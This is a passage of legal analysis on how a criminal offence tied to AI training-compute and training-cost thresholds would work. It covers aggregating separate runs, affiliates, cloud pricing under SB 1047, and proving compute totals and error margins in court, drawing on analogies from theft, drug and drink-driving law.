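If a new law took effect after A's run but before B's, B probably could not rely on the Constitution's bar on retroactive criminal laws, because its own training took place after the law took effect. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia ban on possessing liquor as applied to a man who had bought his lawfully before the ban. B would have a better argument if its run had also finished before the law took effect.

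The ten days after the crossing could count as one offence or ten. The House bill counts each day separately for its civil penalties. Without similar wording in a criminal statute, courts would probably find only one offence. In *Bell v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a man who had driven two women across a state line for prostitution had committed one crime, because Congress had not clearly made it two.

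The Massachusetts bill's first duties apply "before beginning to train a covered model", so if breaking them were a crime, the offence would be complete at the first training operation. This works for a developer that plans one very large run, but badly for one that does a smaller run and decides two years later to extend it past the threshold. A court would probably have to treat the extension as the beginning, since the first run was lawful when it took place.

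### How criminal law adds up other quantities

Criminal law often adds separate acts together, but usually only if something connects them. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, lets prosecutors combine thefts committed under "one scheme or course of conduct", even from different victims. A clerk who takes $100 a week for a year can therefore be charged with stealing $5,200. If the combined amount raises the maximum sentence, then under the reasoning of *Apprendi* the prosecution must prove both the scheme and the amounts to the jury.

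California has loosened this connection. Its theft law let prosecutors combine related thefts committed with one intention, one impulse and one plan. In 2024 voters approved Proposition 36, which lets prosecutors add up the value of separate thefts in a single charge and does not mention a plan.

In federal drug law, whether prosecutors can add together the quantities from separate sales depends on the crime charged. In *United States v. Rowe* (2019), a man had been convicted of distributing at least 1,000 grams of heroin. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors could not reach that weight by adding up separate sales, because each sale was a separate crime. A conspiracy is a single crime however many sales it involves, so prosecutors can add them up if they prove the agreement that connects them. Appeals courts disagree about how much of the total then counts against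 each member. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Stoddard* (2018) that the jury must find the amount attributable to the individual defendant or reasonably foreseeable to him.

Australia's Criminal Code expressly lets prosecutors combine drug quantities. They can prove the quantity in a trafficking charge by showing that the defendant took part in an organised commercial activity involving repeated trafficking, and that the activity as a whole handled the required amount. They must prove that this activity existed, but not the exact date or quantity of each sale. Another provision lets them combine separate offences that took place within a set number of days. They then need to show only that the offences were close in time, which is much easier to prove than a plan. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly adds up losses from hacking over any one-year period for some of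 its penalties.

Jurors may also have to agree on which acts to include. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), a case about running a continuing drug enterprise, the Supreme Court required the jury to agree on the specific violations that made up the "series" in the statute. In *Kent v. State* (2016), a theft case, however, the highest criminal court in Texas held that jurors must agree that the total passed the threshold but need not agree on every theft.

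The Texas approach seems to suit training runs better. The violations in *Richardson* were crimes in themselves, whereas a training run below the threshold is lawful and matters only as part of the total. If Northmoor's total came from five runs and jurors doubted different ones, they could still convict as long as each juror was sure that the remaining runs together exceeded 10^26.

### A connection through the parameters

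Unlike separate thefts, training runs in a series are physically connected, because each run starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. A statute could add up the compute used in every run in the series. The prosecution would then have to prove only that the defendant started from a particular model, not that there was a plan, a business or an agreement.

If the law required a common plan, A's operations would not count against Company B, because the two companies never dealt with each other. If the law instead counted all training done on the same parameters, B would be guilty even though it did only 36 percent of the training. Drug possession is similar, in that someone who adds 40 grams of heroin to a bag that already holds 70 possesses 110 grams, whoever supplied the first 70. But the person with the bag can weigh it, whereas a downloaded model does not come with a reliable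 record of the operations used to train it.

A rule based on descent would also miss some large projects. A company could train ten specialised models with 5 × 10^25 operations each and build a product that sends every question to the most suitable one. The models would share no parameters, so none of the rules above would clearly add their training together. If the company averaged the ten models into one, the Commission's method would count all 5 × 10^26 operations.

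### Old model families and split runs

Critics of unlimited addition can object that it would eventually cover every model a company kept improving. Suppose Northmoor trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and updates it four times a year, using 4 × 10^24 each time. The twenty-first update, a little over five years later, takes the total past 10^26. Northmoor would commit the crime by running that update, even though it is no bigger than the earlier ones and may make no noticeable difference to what the model can do.

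The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if each version starts from the previous one's parameters. If a company trains a new base model from scratch, the compute count restarts at zero. The European Commission likewise treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider later does to it as part of the same model. The objection is also much weaker against a licensing offence than against a ban. Northmoor would know years in advance that it was approaching the threshold and could apply for a licence, whereas a ban would force it to stop improving the product.

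The opposite rule, which looks at each run separately, is easy to evade. Developers regularly save a model's parameters during training so that they can recover from a crash. Northmoor could train a model to 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, load the saved parameters the next morning and do another 6 × 10^25. The model would be practically the same as one trained without the break. A proportional rule has a similar weakness unless it adds up the modifications, because a company could exceed Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent threshold many times over in rounds of 14 percent.

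A time limit would protect old model families but let developers avoid the threshold by waiting. If only the previous two years counted, Northmoor's quarterly updates would never reach the threshold, but another developer could do 9 × 10^25 operations, wait two years and do the same again. Few companies would want to wait that long in such a fast-moving field, but a limit of a few weeks would be much more tempting to exploit.

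American law on cash reporting combines a short counting period with a rule against evasion. Banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in a day. A customer could avoid the report by spreading deposits over a week, so Congress made it a separate crime to break up transactions to evade reporting. A compute law could likewise add up runs over two years and punish anyone who delayed or divided training to stay below the threshold. The prosecution would have to prove that purpose only if the runs were spread over more than two years.

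### Affiliates and contractors

A company can also divide training among its own subsidiaries. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is "large", but it has no equivalent rule for compute. If one Northmoor subsidiary did 7 × 10^25 operations and another did 4 × 10^25, each could argue that it was a separate person and had not used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Prosecutors would answer that the parent company directed the whole project and therefore used all the compute.

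New York's law makes that answer easier to reach because it defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The Massachusetts bill uses the same words. Two subsidiaries following one plan would count as one person with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The prosecution would have to prove the plan, much as it proves a scheme in a theft case. Companies A and B would still be treated separately because they are unconnected.

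The House bill also uses affiliates only to decide which developers are large. Its definition of an affiliate is defective, because it describes an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control, and a criminal statute that adds up a corporate group's compute should do the same.

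Contractors are easier to deal with because the law already has rules for people who act through others. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes another person to commit a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. If Northmoor hired two firms to do half of the training each, it would not avoid guilt just because it had performed no operations itself. The European guidelines similarly count work done on a provider's behalf as part of the provider's own model. When a consortium has a model developed, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

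Fine-tuning services are harder to classify. Many AI companies will train a copy of their model on a customer's data, using the company's own chips and without releasing the parameters. The customer decides what the model should learn, but the company performs the operations. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and suggests that control of the parameters may be an important factor, which points to the company. If a thousand customers each ordered 10^23 operations, the company would perform 10^26 in total. But each customer would have a different copy, so a rule based on descent would add only 10^23 to each copy's total.

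## Training cost in dollars as an element

Some drafters have added a minimum dollar cost alongside the compute threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. If a legislature used that definition in a criminal offence, the prosecution would have to prove that the training exceeded both thresholds.

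### Why drafters added money

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, added the cost condition in June 2024 to spare small companies. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told a public meeting, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The blogger thezvi thought that after the change nobody could seriously claim the bill would affect academics or small businesses. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also had a $100 million cost condition, but Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that it separately exempted universities engaged in academic research.

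A cost condition also addresses the problem that a fixed operation count becomes outdated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) observed that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and that testing them rigorously might make no sense once much larger models existed. Under the cost condition, the law would stop covering such models once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million.

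The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, called the $100 million line "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely exceeded it. Its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), cites as evidence that many startups had raised more than $100 million. But a company can spend that money on salaries and on several models, so the amount raised does not show what any one model cost to train.

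thezvi had the opposite worry, that the law would weaken every year as computing became cheaper. State officials could have changed the operation count from 2027 but not the dollar figure. As thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, pointed out, they could therefore have made the law narrower but not broader, because lowering the operation count would not bring in a model that cost less than $100 million.

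### What a jury would decide under SB 1047's clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it, counted only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data. The developer had to calculate that cost using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", regardless of what it had paid. The clause qualified this with "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

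Those last six words leave unclear whether a jury must find the true cost, with the developer's figure serving only as evidence, or decide whether the developer's own estimate was reasonable. Suppose Northmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, surveys cloud prices carefully and estimates $95 million, but an economist later convinces the jury that the true figure was $105 million. The model meets the cost condition if the true cost matters, but Northmoor has committed no crime if the test is whether its estimate was reasonable.

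A court would probably choose the second question, because the six words would have almost no effect under the first, and because the rule of lenity favours the defendant in a close case. The prosecution would then have to prove that Northmoor's estimate was unreasonable and that a reasonable one would have exceeded $100 million. This is close to proving negligence, so the definition would add a mental element even if the offence itself mentioned none. That element would apply only to the cost, since the six words do not qualify the number of operations.

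Under this reading, a cautious developer that reasonably estimated $102 million would meet the condition even if the true cost was $98 million. A developer that made no estimate could argue that there was nothing to assess, though a court would almost certainly ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated. The clause specifies the date for pricing the computing but not whether to count the planned or the actual amount. If Northmoor plans 28 million chip-hours at $3.50 each, it expects to spend $98 million. If crashes extend the run to 30 million chip-hours, the cost rises to $105 million, and it is unclear whether the company can still rely on its original estimate.

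The Massachusetts Senate's bill copies the clause, including the six words. Legislators who want the jury to find the true cost should leave those words out.

### One training run at several prices

Suppose Northmoor trains a model using 30 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, with 8-bit numbers and at half the chips' peak speed. That is about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, just over the compute threshold. The computing costs $75 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, $105 million at $3.50 and $135 million at $4.50. The cost passes $100 million at about $3.33 per chip-hour.

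Prices in autumn 2026 were both above and below that figure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from specialist cloud companies in mid-October and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised prices. One such company, Nebius, raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that a price series from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September.

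| Price used | Per chip-hour | 30 million chip-hours | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, early August | $2.69 | $80.7 million | No |
| Completed rentals, mid-October | $2.74 | $82.2 million | No |
| Ornn, early September | $3.28 | $98.4 million | No |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $105.9 million | Yes |
| Nebius list price, October | $4.50 | $135 million | Yes |

EconoTimes warns against comparing its two measures directly, because they use different data and periods. SB 1047's phrase "average market prices" does not specify which to use. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, which makes it appropriate for a customer buying 30 million hours. The advertised figure comes from 36 listings by 34 companies, and a customer that size would expect a discount. If the jury had to judge only whether Northmoor's estimate was reasonable, the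 company could use the lower figure and would very probably win.

SB 1047 also did not specify which chip to price. In 2024 thezvi cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. On the natural reading, a developer prices the chips it used, so a developer with old equipment could meet the cost condition while a competitor doing the same number of operations on newer chips did not.

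The bill would have complicated the figure further by raising the $100 million threshold with inflation every year from 2026. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, the threshold would be $103 million in 2026 and about $106 million in 2027. Northmoor's $105 million run would be above the 2026 threshold but below the 2027 one.

### Owned chips, discounts and credits

Using market prices spares the court from working out what the developer paid. Suppose Northmoor owns 15,000 H100s and paid $42,000 for each, including its share of the servers and networking. The run takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days. The equipment cost $630 million, but Northmoor will also use it for other work. If its accountants spread the purchase over four years of continuous use, each chip costs $1.20 an hour and the run costs $36 million. Over six years, the figures are $0.80 and $24 million. Electricity and maintenance would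 add to both.

An offence based on the developer's own accounts would therefore depend on how long the developer expected its chips to last, and such estimates are already controversial. 정 notes that the investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming too long a life for their AI chips. SB 1047 would instead have priced the run at cloud rates, which comes to $105 million at $3.50 an hour.

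Discounts raise the same problem. A customer with 30 percent off would pay $73.5 million for that run. Cloud companies also give developers credits for free computing, sometimes as part of an investment, and a developer that trained entirely on credits might be billed nothing. If a statute used the price paid, a cloud company could keep a developer below the threshold by offering discounts or credits. Neither would make a difference under SB 1047.

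### Spending and revenue thresholds

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a company's total AI development spending instead of the cost of one model. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on "AI-related development expenditures" in the previous 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. These sums determine which developers must publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. The bill's criminal clause, which concerns emergency orders, does not depend on them.

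The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company expenses them immediately or spreads them over several years. Northmoor's $630 million would therefore count in full, regardless of how long the chips will last. But if Northmoor used the chips half the time to answer customers' questions, it could argue that only $315 million was for development. Free credits might not count, because the developer has paid nothing for them.

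The affiliate rule needs more detail before anyone uses it in a criminal statute. If one Northmoor subsidiary pays another $105 million for computing that cost the second subsidiary $36 million to provide, adding their spending gives $141 million. Group accounts normally cancel internal payments, and a court would probably do the same, but the bill does not require it. The period also moves forward every month, so a company could be "large" in March and not in April, and an indictment would have to specify the date.

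SB 53, the California Legislature's current law, decides whether a frontier developer is "large" using only its group's revenue in the previous calendar year, with a threshold of $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed $100 million, again to protect startups. Revenue is easier to prove than training cost because nobody has to divide spending between projects, and a company knows by January whether it is above the threshold. But revenue provides no information about the model. A phone company with huge sales would be "large" as soon as it trained one frontier model, while a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not be "large" under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

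### How courts prove value in theft cases

Criminal courts often have to assign dollar values. Stealing federal property carries up to ten years in prison if the property is worth more than $1,000, and up to one year otherwise. Under *Apprendi*, the jury must find that value beyond a reasonable doubt. Congress made the value easier to prove by defining it as the greatest of several figures, including market value and cost price, wholesale or retail. California's standard jury instruction on theft similarly uses the highest price the property would reasonably have fetched on the open market. SB 1047 used an average, which would have made the cost of training harder for prosecutors to prove.

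In *People v. Tijerina* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that the price a shop charges is sufficient proof of value unless there is evidence that it does not reflect the retail market. A prosecutor could offer Nebius's list price in the same way, but Northmoor could easily answer that large customers seldom pay it.

When stolen property has no clear market value, New York's theft law uses the cost of replacing it. If the jury cannot establish that cost either, the law treats the property as worth less than $250. A compute statute would need a similar rule for developers that design chips for their own use and never rent them out. It could use the price of renting enough ordinary chips to do the same training.

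The comparison with theft is limited because a jury that doubts the value of stolen goods can still convict the defendant of a lesser offence. A crime that used SB 1047's definition would leave the jury no lesser offence unless the legislature also created one without the cost condition.

Cost can also matter at sentencing. SB 1047 set civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If a legislature turned these penalties into criminal fines, the jury would have to find the cost even if the offence had no cost condition. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court applied *Apprendi* to criminal fines. The company's maximum fine for storing mercury without a permit depended on the number of days of violation, so the jury had to find that number.

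### Better records but a moving line

Invoices and audited accounts record a developer's spending. A cloud company's bill shows how many chip-hours the developer bought and at what price, so the cost can be calculated without knowing utilisation. Large spending can also help prove the number of operations. A developer that spent $300 million renting H100s at $3 an hour bought 100 million chip-hours. If it used them all to train one model with 16-bit numbers, it would pass 10^26 operations even at 30 percent utilisation. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer did not use the chips for something else.

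However, cost also depends on the engineers' skill and on market prices. If Northmoor's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed instead of 50, the same training would take 37.5 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from $90 million to $112.5 million, although the model would be no more capable.

If the price of an operation fell by 30 percent a year, $100 million would buy about six times as many operations after five years, and a developer could use nearly all of them without crossing the cost threshold. thezvi, who supported SB 1047, expected the cost condition to weaken the bill in this way. But prices can also rise. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius's October price increase was its second in three months. At Ornn's prices, a run of 35 million chip-hours would have cost $94 million if it started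 in early August 2026 and $115 million if it started a month later. Only the later run would have met the cost condition, although the training was the same.

A legislature could remove much of the uncertainty by having an agency publish a binding hourly price for each type of chip every quarter. Congress can let officials fill in part of a criminal law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances. With an official price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, the $100 million threshold would be about 28.6 million chip-hours, and the jury would need to decide only how many hours the developer had used.

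## Proving the total in court

An expert cannot measure how many operations were used to train a finished AI model the way a laboratory can weigh seized drugs. The expert has to reconstruct the total from records that the developer and its suppliers kept for other reasons, and the defendant usually holds the most informative records.

### From the machines to one figure

Suppose prosecutors charge Northmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, over its second model, which took 1.14 × 10^26 operations by the European Commission's counting method. The training software logged how many tokens it had processed and how fast. The scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs, recorded which of the company's 40,000 chips worked on the model during the 80 days. Engineers also saved copies of the parameters during training, which show the model's size. With these records, an expert can calculate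 the total from parameters and tokens without estimating utilisation.

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it helps to prove | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs and saved parameters | Developer | Tokens and parameters, and so the total | Someone may have edited or deleted them; after a crash, the log may record the same tokens twice |
| Scheduler logs | Developer or cloud company | Which chips ran which job, and when | A job's name may hide its purpose; chips assigned to a job may sit idle |
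| Cloud bills | Cloud company | Chip-hours rented | They omit chips the developer owns and do not show what the chips did |
| Power records | Electricity supplier or data-centre owner | Long periods of heavy use | Other kinds of computing use power in the same way |
| Internal reports and messages | Developer | What staff believed the total was | The figure may be a plan, a rough guess or a boast |
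| Staff testimony | Engineers and managers | Which runs contributed to the model | Witnesses forget, protect colleagues or hope for leniency |

Records from outside the company mostly give an upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power use of 10,000 H100 equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so Northmoor's chips would have used roughly 77,000 megawatt-hours over the 80 days. Meter readings and bills could confirm that the chips ran for about 77 million chip-hours. At full speed, they would have performed 2.76 × 10^26 operations in that time. But the prosecution needs a lower limit. If the experts agree only that a competent developer would reach at least 25 percent utilisation, the lower limit is 0.69 × 10^26, which is below the threshold, and Northmoor would be acquitted. At that utilisation, the prosecution would have to prove about 111 million chip-hours.

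Outside records can expose a large alteration to the logs. If Northmoor had changed its logs to show a total of 0.5 × 10^26, its chips would seem to have run at 18 percent utilisation for 80 days, which its engineers would struggle to explain. A false total of 0.95 × 10^26 would imply a plausible 34 percent. If the true total was only just above the threshold, a small alteration would be enough to bring it below, and the prosecution would need a forgotten backup or an engineer willing to testify.

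### What outsiders can verify

Governments still rely on the compute totals that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them. The paper rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing data, power monitoring and physical inspection are available now, but the methods that would measure or prove a training total still need research.

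Counting operations on the chip itself would be the most direct method. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can tamper with them. A defence lawyer would point out that the developer's own staff could have changed the readings, though this argument is weaker when the count is over the threshold, because the staff would have had little reason to inflate it. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

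Researchers have also worked on ways to verify a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer regularly saves the parameters and records which data it used between saves. An inspector then picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that the results match the saved parameters. Repeating 1 percent of Northmoor's run would take 1,000 H100 equivalents nearly four weeks at half speed. Yonadav Shavit, who proposed a version of this for regulators, leaves secure and efficient protocols to future work.

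Most of this research is about how to show that a developer did no more training than it declared, which is hard because an inspector has to rule out hidden runs. A prosecutor only has to show that the developer did at least a certain amount, which is easier. If investigators seized Northmoor's saved parameters and data records and could reproduce randomly chosen intervals of the training, that would be good evidence that the logged training happened. This method would not work if the company had deleted the records.

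The total is even harder to prove when training takes place at undeclared sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located data centres containing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large ones. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, with no known owner. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Investigators also cannot identify AI training from a steady 10-megawatt load, because cryptocurrency mines and factories draw power in much the same way.

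Software run by a cooperative cloud company can distinguish training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their workloads. Such evidence would seldom prove the total compute used, but it could help investigators obtain a search warrant, which in the United States requires only probable cause. The search might then find the logs.

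### What a margin of error does to proof

Suppose the true total may be up to 30 percent below the expert's estimate, the margin that the European Commission allows developers. The whole range then lies above 10^26 only if the estimate exceeds about 1.43 × 10^26 (10^26 divided by 0.7). Northmoor's figure of 1.14 × 10^26 is well below that.

| The true total may be below the estimate by | Estimate needed for the whole range to exceed 10^26 |
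|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 10 percent | 1.11 × 10^26 |
| 20 percent | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| 30 percent | 1.43 × 10^26 |
| 50 percent | 2 × 10^26 |

The expert has to explain what the percentage refers to. If "30 percent" means that the estimate may be up to 30 percent above the true total, the lowest possible total is the estimate divided by 1.3. An estimate just over 1.3 × 10^26 is then enough to show that the true total exceeded 10^26.

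Jurors could easily mistake a range of error for a probability of guilt. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^26, give or take 30 percent, runs from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the true total exceeds a threshold of 10^26 is 78 percent. If the errors are normally distributed and the range covers 95 percent of them, the chance is about 86 percent. The expert would have to justify one of these assumptions before offering either percentage.

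Both calculations also leave out everything else the jury knows. The 84 percent chance that Northmoor's first model was over the threshold came only from the estimate of 1.05 × 10^26 and its standard error of 0.05 × 10^26. Suppose that, of every 100 developers training near the threshold, 90 stop at 0.98 × 10^26 for fear of prison and 10 go on to 1.08 × 10^26. If the expert's estimate for one of them is 1.05 × 10^26, the chance that this developer crossed the threshold is only about 20 percent, because most of the developers stopped just under it and the method sometimes overestimates. An email in which a manager orders the team to keep going past 10^26 would raise the probability.

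An error range also leaves out plain mistakes, such as counting another team's chips towards the model's total. The forensic science blog post *An Odd Ruling on DUI Error Statistics?* (2011) makes this distinction for blood tests. A laboratory can calculate and should report its equipment's measurement error, but lawyers traditionally deal with mislabelled samples and falsified data by tracing who handled the evidence and by cross-examination.

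### How courts treat measured limits for drivers

Judges have disagreed about whether a jury may see a breath or blood result without its margin of error. In *State v. Fausto*, after five days of evidence about a breath-testing machine called the DataMaster, three judges in Washington State barred prosecutors from using a result unless they also presented a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. The King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* (2010) records that the state allowed machines to read up to 5 percent too high or too low, so two readings above a legal limit could have a corrected average below it.

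A higher court reversed that rule, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the reversal. In *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division*, Judge Appelwick (2013) reasoned that forensic toxicologists generally accept breath results without an interval, and that witnesses knew of no other state programme that calculated one. Uncertainty therefore affects how much weight jurors give a result, and it is up to defendants to bring evidence of it. Judges can still exclude an unreliable result in a particular case.

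In an example from the opinion, a driver's two readings average 0.1505, just above the 0.15 at which Washington's penalties increase. The 99 percent interval runs from 0.1387 to 0.1608, so its midpoint is slightly below 0.15. If the errors are symmetrical, the driver's true level is about as likely to be below 0.15 as above it, even though the printed result is above.

In *People v. Jabrocki*, Michigan trial judge Peter Wadel excluded a blood-alcohol result because the police laboratory had not reported its uncertainty, according to *Admission of Blood Results Uncertain in Michigan*, published by the state's appellate defender office (SADO). The result was 0.29, more than three and a half times the legal limit of 0.08. The May 2011 opinion called reporting an error rate "an essential element" of the testing method, according to Forensic Resources. Other courts need not follow a trial judge's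 ruling. This one also seems excessive, since an error large enough to bring 0.29 below 0.08 would mean that the test hardly worked at all.

The police laboratory did change its practice. In a letter about blood tests for cannabis, Fillinger (2020), a technical leader at the laboratory, explained that the laboratory reports uncertainty in every alcohol case because the law sets limits for alcohol. It did not have to for THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, because there was no limit to compare the result with. An offence based on a compute threshold would create the same need for an error figure, but a law against lying to inspectors might not.

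An expert on training compute would find it much harder to give such a figure. Police use the same model of breath machine thousands of times a year, and technicians can check it against a solution of known strength. Every large training run is different, and outsiders rarely learn the true total. The prosecution could ask developers for records of some past runs, have its expert estimate the totals from outside evidence alone, and compare the estimates with the records. Without such a test, the expert's "30 percent" would rest on little more than professional judgment.

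Prosecutors in England and Wales allow for error in breath tests before a case reaches trial. The legal limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but they do not charge drivers whose reading is below 40, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic*. The Home Office (1983) explained this margin when it introduced breath machines as evidence. A machine passed its calibration check if it read a 35-microgram sample as anything from 32 to 38, so a working machine could read 3 micrograms too high. Charging only from 40 upwards was meant to ensure that everyone prosecuted had exceeded 35. Courts also use the lower of the driver's two readings.

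The British margin is about 14 percent of the limit. A prosecutor who applied the same percentage to a compute limit of 10^26 operations would charge from about 1.14 × 10^26, but the British margin was based on the known behaviour of particular machines. If a compute estimate could be 30 percent too high, the prosecutor would have to charge from about 1.43 × 10^26.

British drink-driving law also includes an assumption that helps the prosecution. Police test drivers after they have stopped driving, when their alcohol level may have changed. Section 15 of the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 therefore requires courts to assume that the alcohol level at the time of the alleged offence was not lower than in the specimen. A driver can rebut the assumption by proving that they drank after driving and would otherwise have been within the limit. According to Niekirk's *Road traffic law*, the court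 in *Millard v DPP* (1990) held that drivers could not rebut it in any other way.

Section 15 covers the time between the driving and the test, but it does not make the machine's reading conclusive. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance notes that courts presume such devices work properly, but a driver can bring evidence that the reading was wrong. A similar compute law might assume that a model's final total was no lower than the last total its developer reported. That would help prosecutors if the developer kept training after its report and then lost its records, but not if it never reported a total.

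### Putting the expert and the records before a jury

In an American federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Some judges had left weaknesses in an expert's method for jurors to consider. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change, explains that the amended rule rejects this approach.

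An expert who worked from Northmoor's logs would probably satisfy the rule, but one who multiplied the company's chip-hours by 41 percent only because other companies had reported that utilisation might not. Even if the expert passes this test, the jury must still find the total proved beyond a reasonable doubt. State courts have their own rules, and judges in Washington ask whether scientists in the field generally accept the method. Most engineers would accept both standard ways of calculating compute, though they might still disagree about the inputs.

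The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which limits the use of written reports. The leading case on laboratory evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had offered sworn certificates stating that a substance was cocaine and giving its weight, without calling the analysts who signed them. The Court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine those analysts. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), it held that a different analyst could not simply present the absent one's findings.

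The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). A substitute expert had given his own opinion about some drugs, relying on an absent analyst's notes. The Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if true, the prosecution is offering them as true. The right to confrontation covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use in a prosecution. As the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) points out, the Court did not decide whether the notes were testimonial.

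Northmoor's own logs should be admitted with little difficulty. Federal appeals courts have generally held that data a machine produces automatically are not a person's statement, and companies do not usually keep operating records for use in a prosecution. But if a government engineer searches the seized servers, decides which 600 jobs belonged to the model and writes a report for the trial, the expert who adds up the compute from those jobs cannot simply vouch for the engineer's selection. The prosecution should call the engineer to testify too, and should plan for the chance that the engineer has left the government by then.

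A company cannot withhold records because they would incriminate it, since the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two small companies argued that producing their records would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had to produce them, but barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he personally had done so. Northmoor's chief engineer would therefore have to hand over the training logs, but if the engineer were tried, prosecutors would have to show by other means where the logs came from.

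If a developer never kept a log of its training compute, prosecutors cannot obtain one by subpoena. Federal law punishes anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation with up to 20 years in prison, but failing to keep a log is not destroying one.

### When the developer kept no records

A legislature might want to presume that a developer without records crossed the threshold. English courts sometimes accept rules that require the accused to prove a fact. *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) concerned a man who was drunk in a parked car and had a defence if he could prove that he was not likely to drive while over the limit. The House of Lords held that this burden was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because he was best placed to know what he was going to do.

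The prosecution still had to prove that Sheldrake was over the limit, and his offence carried at most three months in prison. The maximum was ten years in an appeal decided with his, about membership of a banned organisation. A majority held in that appeal that the accused only had to raise enough evidence to put the defence in issue, after which the prosecution had to disprove it. A compute offence with a long sentence looks more like the membership case. A British court might refuse to make a developer prove its innocence, even if the court accepted that the developer knows its own compute total best.

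American law is less flexible. *Sandstrom*, which barred telling jurors that the law presumes intent, would rule out an instruction that they must presume a total above 10^26. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down a presumption that a gun found on someone with a conviction for violence had crossed a state line. The government argued that the owner could better explain where the gun came from, but the Court replied that convenience could not justify a presumption when the proved fact had no rational connection with the presumed one.

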